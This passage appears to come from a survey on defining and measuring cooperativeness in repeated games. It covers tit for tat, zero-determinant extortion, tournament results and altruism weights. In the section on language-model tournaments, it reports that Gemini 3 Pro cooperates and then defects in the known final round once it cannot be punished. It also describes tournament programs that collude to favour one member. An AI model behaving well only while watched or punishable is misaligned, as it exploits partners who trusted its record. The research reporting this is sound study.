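The agent is nice and provocable, except when its estimates are wrong or a gain is too small to reach the threshold. It is more forgiving than tit for tat in one respect, since its punishment ends on schedule even if the partner has not gone back to cooperating. It is harder to say whether the agent is clear, because the partner cannot see the running total. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish learner against the agent, the learner came to cooperate, while a learner trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to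 exploit that cooperator. But the learning took place over many practice games, and a partner in a single match would have much less experience to learn from.

In a follow-up, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, set out three measures that need only payoffs. The first is what a policy earns against itself. The second, safety, is what it earns against a selfish partner minus what a selfish policy would earn there. The third is the incentive it gives a partner, meaning what the partner earns by cooperating minus what it earns by being selfish. The average scores from the Coin game give these values:

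| Policy | Score against itself | Safety | Partner's incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 69 | −58 | −39 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Strict Grim | 2 | 0 | −58 |

Strict Grim turns selfish permanently as soon as its partner makes a move that differs from the one strict Grim's own cooperative policy prescribes. Two agents trained separately will differ in harmless details, such as which way to walk around the board, so strict Grim treats even a cooperator as a defector and ends up with the same scores as a selfish agent. Detecting defection by what the partner gained, rather than by its moves, avoids most of these false alarms.

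To use the method, the agent has to know the partner's payoffs, see its moves and be able to simulate the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich also assume that only one pair of policies maximises the total, so they avoid the problem of choosing between good outcomes, which makes Bach or Stravinsky difficult. Because the designer has defined cooperation as maximising the sum of the points, the labels still depend on the units, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player's points were multiplied by 10, the "cooperative" policy would have that player grab every coin.

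### Judging a partner by results alone

The follow-up deals with games in which an agent cannot see what its partner does. In Fishery, for example, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1 point. If left alone, they swim to the other side and mature, and are then worth 3 points to the agent there. Neither agent can see whether the other is taking young fish, but each can see how well its own fishing is going.

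Peysakhovich and Lerer's agent uses its own rewards to judge whether its partner is cooperating. It learns a cooperative and a selfish policy as before, then estimates its average reward from cooperating with a cooperator and from cooperating with a defector. It sets a threshold between these two averages, usually close to the one for a cooperator. It cooperates while its actual average reward is above the threshold and plays selfishly otherwise. They prove two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards do not depend on the starting point. If the partner cooperates, both players get the full cooperative payoff. If the partner's policy keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection.

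This rule tolerates more defections from a partner with a longer record of cooperation, whereas Axelrod had praised tit for tat for reacting to a defection however good the relationship had been until then. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3 per round against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, so the threshold might be 2.7. After 10 rounds of mutual cooperation, two defections would bring the agent's average below 2.7. After 100 rounds, it would take 12. A partner can restore cooperation by letting the agent exploit it until the average recovers, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

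Rewards also depend on luck. An agent that judges its partner by rewards may punish a cooperator because the fishing was poor, or fail to punish a defector because the harm has not yet appeared. Peysakhovich and Lerer demonstrate the second problem with a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. In a riskier version, the other player loses 2/p points with probability p, so the expected loss is the same. If p is 0.1, a defector who scores five times has a 59% chance of doing no visible harm. In short matches of the risky game, defectors exploited the agent that looked only at its rewards, but they could not exploit the earlier agent, which judged each move by its expected effects.

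## How later tournaments revised the four properties

Axelrod's tournaments always carried out the move a program chose. In practice, messages get garbled and actions misfire, so later tournaments added noise, a small probability that a move is switched to its opposite. Noise exposed a weakness in tit for tat, and this and other discoveries led researchers to revise Axelrod's list. The newer lists are better guides to scoring well, but some of their properties have little to do with being cooperative.

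### Mistakes and generosity

Suppose Row means to cooperate in round 2 but defects by mistake. The table shows what follows, with Row's move first, C for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C (mistake) | D, C (mistake) |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

After a mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each retaliating for the other's last retaliation. Because tit for tat copies mistakes just as it copies deliberate moves, they average 2.5 points per round instead of 3 until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. Over a long enough match, they spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four outcomes, however rare mistakes are, and average 2.25 points, the same as two players who choose by coin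 toss. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, attribute the problem to tit for tat being too provocable and lacking generosity and contrition.

Generous tit for tat forgives some defections. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes a version that forgives 10% of them, so a mistaken defection sets off nine retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. If it forgave a third, the average would be two. But by the calculation used earlier for provocability, if the agent forgives more than a third of defections, even a partner who expects a very long relationship gains by defecting.

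Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, bases each move on its own last payoff. It repeats its move after getting 5 or 3 and switches after getting 1 or 0. Suppose Row and Column both use it and are cooperating when Row defects by mistake. Row gets 5 and keeps defecting, while Column gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

The next table compares these policies. The first column of figures gives each policy's long-run average when it plays a copy of itself and 1% of moves go wrong. The second gives what a partner who always defects would earn if no moves went wrong.

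| Policy | Average with a copy | Constant defector's average |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous, forgives 10% | 2.91 | 1.4 |
| Generous, forgives a third | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 3 |

Generosity is arguably part of cooperativeness, at least for agents that make mistakes, because forgiveness in Axelrod's sense isn't enough to end a cycle of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players.

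Win-stay, lose-shift is a weaker case. If it defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it gets a payoff of 5, so it keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. Against a constant defector, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns as much on average as a cooperator would. A tester who paired it only with copies of itself would miss both problems.

### Fixing the relation between two scores

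In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can dictate how the two average scores relate, whatever the other player does. They called the policies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after the algebra in their proof. Such a policy needs only four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. It works as follows:

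1. Over a long match, increases and decreases in how often Row cooperates must cancel out, so the average change from one round to the next is zero.
2. Row's policy fixes the expected change after each outcome. If Row has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability 0.8, the change is −0.2.
3. Row chooses its probabilities so that the change after each outcome is proportional to some combination of the two players' payoffs in that round.
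4. Since the changes average zero, the combination must average zero too.

Suppose Row wants its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be twice Column's. The combination is then Row's gain minus twice Column's. It equals −2 after mutual cooperation, −9 after Column exploits Row, 6 after Row exploits Column, and 0 after mutual defection. Dividing these values by 10 gives the changes in Row's probability of cooperating, relative to repeating its last move. Row's extortionate strategy is therefore to cooperate with probabilities 0.8, 0.1, 0.6 and 0 after these four outcomes.

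For a generous strategy, the baseline is instead the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. If Row wants its shortfall from 3 to be twice Column's, the same method gives cooperation probabilities of 1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. Tit for tat is the special case that makes the two scores equal. Each cell below gives the policy's average score first and its partner's second.

| Policy | Partner always cooperates | Partner tosses a coin | Partner always defects |
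|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 3.5, 2.25 | 2.47, 1.74 | 1, 1 |
| Tit for tat | 3, 3 | 2.25, 2.25 | 1, 1 |
| Generous | 3, 3 | 2.12, 2.56 | 0.78, 1.89 |

A self-interested partner does best by always cooperating with any of the three players. Against the extortioner, it earns 2.25 by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting. Against the generous player, it earns 3 and 1.89, a slightly smaller difference. An evaluator who measured only whether an agent makes cooperation worthwhile would therefore rate the extortioner above the generous player, though the extortioner keeps two thirds of the gains. Axelrod's first property, niceness, distinguishes the two, because the extortioner defects in a fifth of the rounds that follow mutual cooperation.

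Extortion also fails when extortioners meet. Each holds its own gain at twice the other's, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so both end up with 1. The same happens when this extortioner plays against tit for tat, which keeps the two scores equal. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion cannot be the end point of evolution, though it can help cooperation get started. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) shows that, except in very small populations, selection replaces extortioners with generous players, which then resist replacement by extortioners.

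Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a small tournament in 2012 in which some zero-determinant strategies reportedly did well. Glynatsi and colleagues say that later tournaments have not generally repeated that result, and suggest that these strategies try to exploit everyone and can't return to mutual cooperation when they meet a strong opponent.

Experiments with people have given conflicting results. *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) describes one in which extortioners outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than generous players did. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), people cooperated as much with an extortionate program as with a generous one, and more so as time went on. Half of the extortionate players scored more than mutual cooperation would have given them. A tournament organiser would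 count that as success, but the extortioners' human opponents earned less for the same amount of cooperation.

### Controlling scores when the game changes

Press and Dyson's proof assumes that every round is the same game. McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, extend score control to games whose payoffs depend on a changing state. They prove that a player can enforce a linear relation between the players' long-run scores if its policy satisfies a condition linking each round to the next. Roughly, the player has to make up for any imbalance later. Finding such a policy by hand is hard, so they train a neural network, which they call an enforcer, to satisfy the condition as closely as possible.

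One test used a simplified Coin game with the same payoffs, in which coins of the two colours appear in turn. McAvoy and colleagues trained an enforcer against 100 randomly chosen opponents to keep the two scores equal. After training, whatever policy a partner used, the pair's scores fell close to the line between the scores for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so a partner could raise its own score only by raising the enforcer's.

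Another game has two ways to cooperate. Mild cooperation costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, while full cooperation costs 2.5 and gives 4. Each player nets 2 if both cooperate mildly and 1.5 if both cooperate fully. The enforcer, again aiming only for equal scores, gave a selfish partner reason to settle on mild cooperation, the better outcome. It worked without a label for the cooperative action, which is an advantage over Axelrod's conditions.

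The method still needs both players' payoffs during training, and the result depends on the units of those payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues treat equal scores as a stand-in for fairness only in games where the players' positions are interchangeable. Equal scores can also be low. A player that enforces equality relies on its partner to look for improvements, so two enforcers can stay at mutual defection indefinitely.

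### Programs that enter as a team

All these policies treat a partner according to its moves, but the winners of a 2004 tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work treated partners differently depending on who they were. The rules let a participant submit several programs, and a team from Southampton University submitted 60 of the 233 entries. As Glynatsi and Knight (2020) recount in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, these programs could recognise one another and colluded to raise one member's score, and they took the top three places.

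A program that recognises its team's chosen winner can cooperate in every round while the winner defects, although this lowers their combined score. This program sacrifices more than any reciprocator would, and a tester who saw only these matches would judge it completely generous. But outsiders get none of the benefit, and the team's aim is to finish ahead of them.

Agents can evolve the ability to recognise copies of themselves without anyone designing it. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, studied contests between all pairs of 164 policies in evolving populations and described how this ability emerged. High cooperation between two copies of an agent is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat a different agent.

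### What wins across thousands of tournaments

Most claims about winning properties rest on one tournament or a few opponents. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament and concluded that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoffs. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore varied the conditions on a much larger scale.

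The study used 195 programs from a public library and ran 11,400 trials, for a total of 45,600 tournaments. Each trial drew a random group of 3 to 195 programs and put it through four tournaments: one with a fixed length of up to 200 rounds, one with noise, one with a random ending, and one with both noise and a random ending. Among the tournaments with noise or a random ending, the main analysis included only those where the chance of a mistake or of the match ending was at most 10% per round. This left 1,150 with noise, 1,134 with a random ending and 117 with both.

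Ranks ran from 0 for first place to 1 for last. Tit for tat's median rank in the standard tournaments was 0.34, according to Glynatsi and Knight's earlier analysis. The best program's was 0.007. Harper, Knight and colleagues had trained ten of the top 15 against more than 170 opponents for *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). Many of those opponents were also in the library, which gave the trained programs some advantage. In the noisy tournaments, DBS, a program designed for noise, had a median rank of 0, which means it won at least half of those it entered.

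No program did well in every type of tournament, but the winners had enough in common for Glynatsi and colleagues to propose five properties:

- Be nice if there is no noise or the matches are long.
- Be provocable in short matches and generous in noisy ones.
- Be a little envious, meaning willing to try to outscore the partner.
- Be clever, where Axelrod had advised against it.
- Adapt to the environment, in particular by cooperating about as often as the average program in the tournament.

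The evidence for niceness is fairly strong. In the standard tournaments, programs that more often kept cooperating after mutual cooperation ranked higher (a correlation of 0.5). The evidence for generosity is mixed. Winners of noisy tournaments often cooperated after a partner had exploited them, though closer to half the time than every time. Across all programs, however, those that more often cooperated after being exploited ranked lower, even with noise. Moderate generosity may help a program that is good in other ways, but indiscriminate generosity hurts.

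The advice also depends on which tournaments the researchers count. Glynatsi and Knight's earlier analysis included tournaments with any probability of a match ending after each round, so many matches lasted only a round or two, and the winners of those tournaments cooperated less than 10% of the time. Their later analysis of the same programs limited that probability to 10%, and winners typically cooperated about as often as the average program.

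Niceness, generosity and measured retaliation can be part of a definition of cooperativeness because they help two willing partners reach and keep a good outcome. That reason does not extend to envy and cleverness. Harper and colleagues' trained programs reached mutual cooperation with strong opponents but exploited weak ones. A similar agent bargaining for a client would deal fairly with a tough counterpart and take advantage of a trusting one. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that extorting weak opponents need not prevent cooperation between stronger ones. That may reassure someone who cares about the population as a whole, but the weak opponents still lose.

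Matching the average is not a cooperative property either. In a population that cooperates 20% of the time, an agent following this advice would cooperate about 20% of the time. From that rate, a tester would learn about the agent's partners but very little about the agent.

### Tournaments with language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments that mixed language models with classic programs and let the more successful types multiply. Most tournaments began with two copies of each of 12 types. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave the models the probability that a match would end after each round and prompted them to maximise their total score.

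When a match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16 out of 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% and died out. A 75% chance of ending corresponds to a discount factor of 0.25, at which defecting scores more than cooperating even against Grim, a strategy that punishes one defection by defecting forever. Self-interest therefore gave GPT-4o mini no reason to cooperate, but its cooperation may not reflect a cooperative disposition. Its written reasons included building trust for later rounds, which would probably never come, so it may have misjudged the odds. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes similar behaviour in other experiments, where language models cooperated at high rates that barely changed with the probability of another round.

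In the last tournament, three models played against one another, as well as against a program that tries to infer its opponent's policy and a random player. Each type started with four copies. After being exploited, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Claude 3 Haiku, the most forgiving, finished with 5 copies, GPT-4o mini with 3, and Gemini, the least forgiving, with 6. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so differences of a copy or two could easily be luck.

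Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models. Their overall cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates after a partner's last move, and in the known last round of a ten-round game, are more informative:

| Model | After partner cooperates | After partner defects | In the last round |
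|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

The first two models reciprocate, and GPT-5 Nano hardly reacts to its partner. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so a partner could do well by defecting. The overall cooperation rates are harder to compare because the models faced different partners. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only fixed programs, usually once per pairing, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models. Some of the fixed programs never stopped defecting, so the low cooperation rates after a defection don't show that a model is unforgiving.

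Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round more than half the time, whereas people typically do so 10 to 20% of the time. Affonso takes this as a sign that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not have reasoned backward from the last round. Gemini 3 Pro passes Axelrod's tests for most of the match and then defects once nobody can punish it. Defecting then would earn it more points in a tournament, but would exploit a partner who relied on its earlier record.

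Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write whole strategies instead of choosing individual moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. Simulated populations of 12 players then evolved until only one of the three attitudes remained.

When the attitudes started in equal numbers and there was no noise, cooperative players took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. When noise made 10% of moves go wrong, aggressive takeovers became more common in all 12. In the most cooperative combination, GPT-5.4 Mini revising its own strategies, cooperative takeovers fell from 70% to 42%. When aggressive players also started with two thirds of the population, they took over in 52 to 77% of runs.

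The prompt told the model which attitude to adopt, so these figures measure how well the strategies perform. A model that writes excellent cooperative strategies on request might still choose an aggressive one when the prompt doesn't specify an attitude. Success also depends on the other players. Tewolde and colleagues found that some models did well in a mixed population but did worse as it evolved.

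The wording of a prompt can matter too. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a way to check this, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that keeps the payoffs fixed and varies the persona given to the model, the framing of the instructions and the format of the game's history, with 30 simulations per condition. If a model forgives defections under one wording but not another, a tester who reports its forgiveness as a single number needs to say which prompt produced it.

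## Giving weight to other agents' payoffs

Axelrod's list and its successors describe how a policy responds to a partner. Other researchers define cooperativeness by how much weight the agent's objective gives to its partner's payoff. In the simplest version, the agent maximises its own payoff plus α times the partner's, where α is the altruism weight. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and an agent with α = 1 counts both payoffs equally.

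*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) treats α as a degree of cooperativeness. Its objective is α times the group's welfare plus (1 − α) times the agent's own payoff. If welfare is the sum of the two payoffs, the agent's own payoff has a weight of α + (1 − α) = 1 and the partner's has a weight of α, so this is the same objective as the agent's own payoff plus α times the partner's.

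### Thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have an altruism weight of 1/2. The table shows the value of each outcome to each player, counting half of the other player's payoff.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

If Column cooperates, Row gains 2 by defecting and Column loses 3, so Row cooperates only if α is above 2/3. If Column defects, Row loses 1 by cooperating and Column gains 4, so Row cooperates if α is above 1/4. When α is between 1/4 and 2/3, Row does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector, as in Chicken.

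An agent in this range lets a selfish player exploit it in every round and exploits anyone who always cooperates, which is the reverse of tit for tat. Raising α from 0 to 1/2 therefore makes an agent easier to exploit but no better for a cooperator to play against. Two agents in this range have an equilibrium in which one gets 5 and the other 0.

In the Stag Hunt, no positive α changes an agent's best response to a partner whose move is known. When the move is uncertain, altruism makes the agent more willing to hunt stag, because hunting hare would leave a stag-hunting partner with nothing. The required probability that the partner hunts stag falls from 3/4 for a selfish agent to 3/8 for one with α = 1. In Bach or Stravinsky, altruism doesn't help, and even two pure altruists can fail to coordinate.

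### Aversion to inequality

An altruist's weight on its partner's payoff stays the same whether the partner is richer or poorer. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) proposes an objective for people who dislike unequal outcomes. With two players, the objective is the person's own payoff, minus e times any amount by which the other is ahead, minus g times any amount by which the other is behind. We can think of e as envy and g as guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that g is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than e. Someone with g = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a person who has at least two dollars less.

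In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 − 5g by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so a player with guilt g above 2/5 prefers to cooperate. A player facing a defector gets −5e by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so an inequity-averse player always defects. If both players have guilt above 2/5, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, where both cooperate if they trust each other. If e and g are both 0.6, a player will cooperate only if they are at least 80% sure that the other will too.

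Altruistic and inequity-averse agents differ more sharply in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. A responder with a positive altruism weight accepts any offer, because rejecting it hurts both players. An inequity-averse responder rejects any share below e/(1 + 2e), which is a third of the money if e is 1. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, people often rejected low offers and almost nobody offered less than 20%. Inequity aversion describes people better here, but its drawback as a definition of cooperativeness is that a rejection leaves both players worse off.

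In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave this objective to agents that learn by trial and error. Five agents gathered apples in each of two simulated worlds. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples regrow more slowly where agents have picked many, and never regrow where agents have picked them all. An agent could also fine another, in which case it lost 1 point and the fined agent lost 50. Since the agents earned rewards at different times, each compared its total with the others' totals, giving less weight to older rewards.

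Selfish learners did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two agents in a group of five guilty agents did most of the cleaning. Envy had no such benefit there, but it worked much better than guilt in Harvest. Even one envious agent in a group of five could prevent overharvesting by fining the others, although the fines wasted much of the group's reward.

The effect also depended on how the agents learned. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for inequality, its benefit disappeared. They conclude that the penalty acted partly as an early warning, since overharvesting brings immediate rewards but does harm later. An agent better at foreseeing that harm might have needed less guilt or envy to behave the same way. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation required the whole group to be guilty.

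### Social value orientation as an angle

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources with others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, represent this preference as a target angle. The actual angle is the one whose tangent is the other players' average reward divided by the agent's own reward. This angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° if it gets nothing while the others get something. The agent maximises its own reward minus a weight w times the gap between the actual and target angles.

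This objective doesn't correspond to a fixed altruism weight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both lie at 45°. An agent with a 45° target therefore always defects against a defector, and cooperates with a cooperator only if w is above 2/45 per degree, so it resembles an inequity-averse agent. McKee and colleagues call this target prosocial. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes a prosocial person as one who maximises collective welfare. Such a person would have α = 1 and always cooperate in this game, even against a defector, so two agents labelled prosocial may treat a defector in opposite ways.

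A 90° target can reward an agent for wasting its own payoff. If both players have 3 and the agent throws its own 3 away, the angle rises from 45° to 90°. An agent with w above 1/15 would therefore do this even though nobody benefits. An agent with a fixed altruism weight would never throw its payoff away in this case.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in similar apple-gathering games, again in groups of five. The table gives the average group returns after training.

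| Population's targets | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The most altruistic populations did best in HarvestPatch, but a few agents collected most of the rewards. In Cleanup, varied populations did much better than uniform altruists, so an individual's orientation is a poor predictor of how well its group will do. The 45° agents did barely better than selfish ones, but McKee and colleagues had chosen w by testing populations of 90° agents, and another value might have suited the 45° agents better.

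### Weights that depend on the partner

Some economists let the weight depend on whom a player is dealing with. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer et al., 2014) describes two such models. In one, people are altruistic only toward other altruists. In the other, by Matthew Rabin, people return perceived kindness and try to hurt those who seem hostile.

Baumann proposes a version for artificial agents called gradual tit for tat. The agent estimates its partner's altruism weight and adopts the same weight, perhaps adding a little to give the partner the benefit of the doubt. It can form the estimate in two ways:

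- From the partner's actions, it can start with a probability for each possible weight and update these by Bayes' rule, according to how likely a partner with that weight would be to make each move.
- From its own rewards, it can find the partner's weight that would explain its recent average.

Gradual tit for tat suits games that allow degrees of cooperation, where full cooperation may be unrealistic. It would work less well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents each estimate the other's weight at 0 and set their own weight 0.05 higher. Both still defect, because 0.05 is below the threshold of 1/4, so neither can tell that the other has become more generous.

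The agent can also mistake self-interest for altruism, because a selfish partner that cooperates to protect a long relationship behaves like an altruist until the last round. Baumann left experiments with the method to future work.

### How much altruism a game needs

Altruism weights can also describe games. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) modify a game so that each player maximises its own payoff plus α times the sum of all players' payoffs. The game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some Nash equilibrium of the modified game maximises that sum.

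When only one outcome gives the highest total, the selfishness level is the largest ratio of a player's gain from changing its action to the resulting fall in the total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2. Because the total includes the agent's own payoff, a selfishness level of a corresponds to an altruism weight of a/(1 + a), which here is 2/3, the same threshold as before.

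This measure can distinguish between games that have the same price of anarchy. Suppose each member of a group can pay money into a fund, which doubles and is then shared equally. The price of anarchy is 2 whatever the size of the group. But in a group of four, a contributor gets back half of each dollar, and an altruism weight of 1/3 is enough to make contributing worthwhile. In a group of a hundred, a contributor gets back two cents, and the required weight is almost 1/2.

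Some games have an infinite selfishness level, meaning that no weight below 1 is enough. Apt and Schäfer's examples include a tragedy of the commons, in which users of a shared resource each take too much. The Stag Hunt, Chicken, and Bach or Stravinsky have a selfishness level of 0, because each already has an equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In Chicken, this is an equilibrium where one driver bullies the other into swerving.

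Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, use a stricter standard, that cooperating should be best whatever the others do. Instead of changing the players' objectives, they have selfish players sign a contract to keep a share s of their payoffs and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest share that players can keep while still meeting the standard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 3/5, which gives these payoffs after the transfers:

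| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

When players keep 3/5 of their own payoffs, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 whether it cooperates or defects. A cooperator who meets a defector gets 2, whereas an altruist in the original game would get 0. If players keep less than 3/5, cooperating is strictly better.

The Stag Hunt used here has no self-interest level, because Willis and colleagues require that cooperating raise the total payoff whatever the other players do. Hunting stag alone lowers the total from 6 to 3.

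Published thresholds are easy to misread because researchers write the objective in different ways. The next table gives the threshold at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the same Prisoner's Dilemma under each of five conventions.

| What each player maximises | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Own payoff + α × partner's payoff | α = 2/3 |
| Own payoff + a × total | a = 2 |
| (1 − β) × own payoff + β × average payoff | β = 4/5 |
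| (1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × partner's payoff | δ = 2/5 |
| s × own payoff + (1 − s) × partner's payoff | s = 3/5 |

With more than two players, choosing who receives the transfers can let players keep more of their own payoffs. Willis and colleagues give an example with three players in a circle, each of whom can give up 1 to provide 3 to the next. For helping to be in their interest, the players can keep at most 3/5 of their payoffs if they divide their transfers equally between the other two, but up to 3/4 if they transfer only to the player who helps them.

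Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, extended the measure to games too complex to solve on paper. They trained selfish agents, gradually increased the share of rewards the agents exchanged, and looked for the point where the group performed about as well as it could. In Commons Harvest, a seven-player game much like Harvest, agents could keep 29–33% of their rewards, which corresponds to an altruism weight of between 1/3 and 2/5 on each of the other players. In the seven-player game Clean Up, they could keep 25–29%, for a weight of between 2/5 and 1/2.

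In one Clean Up run, an agent became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples and earned only its share of what the others picked. If the agents had been altruists without a contract, the cleaner would have earned nothing.

These estimates depend on how the agents learned. Agents that had practised alone, and so had never settled into selfish habits with others, learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their rewards than the estimated level. A third game, Externality Mushrooms, was not a social dilemma, although its designers had apparently meant it to reward selfishness. Sharing rewards did not help there because cooperating was already in selfish agents' long-term interest.

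Apt and Schäfer's measure and the one from Willis and colleagues are both calculated from a game's payoffs, so they measure how much altruism or sharing the game requires. Apt and Schäfer nevertheless describe theirs as a measure of players' willingness to cooperate, and Willis and colleagues describe theirs similarly. A tester could use these measures to choose games of graded difficulty, but would have to observe an agent to learn how much weight it gives to others' payoffs.

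### When altruism makes equilibria worse

Baumann's framework assumes, without yet proving it, that total welfare rises with each agent's altruism weight. This isn't true of every game. Suppose two companies exchange data in an old format, and each gets a payoff of 2. If one switches to a better format alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both switch, each gets 4. Selfish companies both switch, because each does better by switching whatever the other does. But if each company gives the other's payoff a weight above 1/2, keeping the old format is also an equilibrium, because switching alone would gain a company 1 and lose the other 2. The total payoff in that equilibrium is 4, while selfish companies would get a total of 8.

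Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for a more general pattern. An altruist stays in some bad situations that a selfish player would leave, because it cares about the harm that leaving would do to others. The researchers studied congestion games, in which players choose among resources, such as roads, that become slower with use; games in which players share the cost of facilities; and games in which players invest in facilities and may duplicate one another's work. The table shows their limits on the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. For the investment games, it is the highest possible total benefit divided by the total benefit in the worst equilibrium.

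| Kind of game | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, each user large enough to affect delays | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Congestion, each user negligibly small | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Sharing costs among n players | n | 2n | No limit |
| Investing in facilities | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both congestion rows assume that delays increase linearly with use. The figures describe the worst game of each kind, so altruism may still help in a typical one. Altruism also tends to improve the best equilibrium, though it doesn't ensure that players reach it. For congestion games with large users, the upper bound on the price of stability falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1.

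Altruism is not always harmful when users are large. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of this work, cites an upper limit of 4/(3 + α) on the price of anarchy when everyone chooses one resource from the same list and nobody randomises. This limit falls from 1.33 to 1 as the level of altruism, α, rises from 0 to 1.

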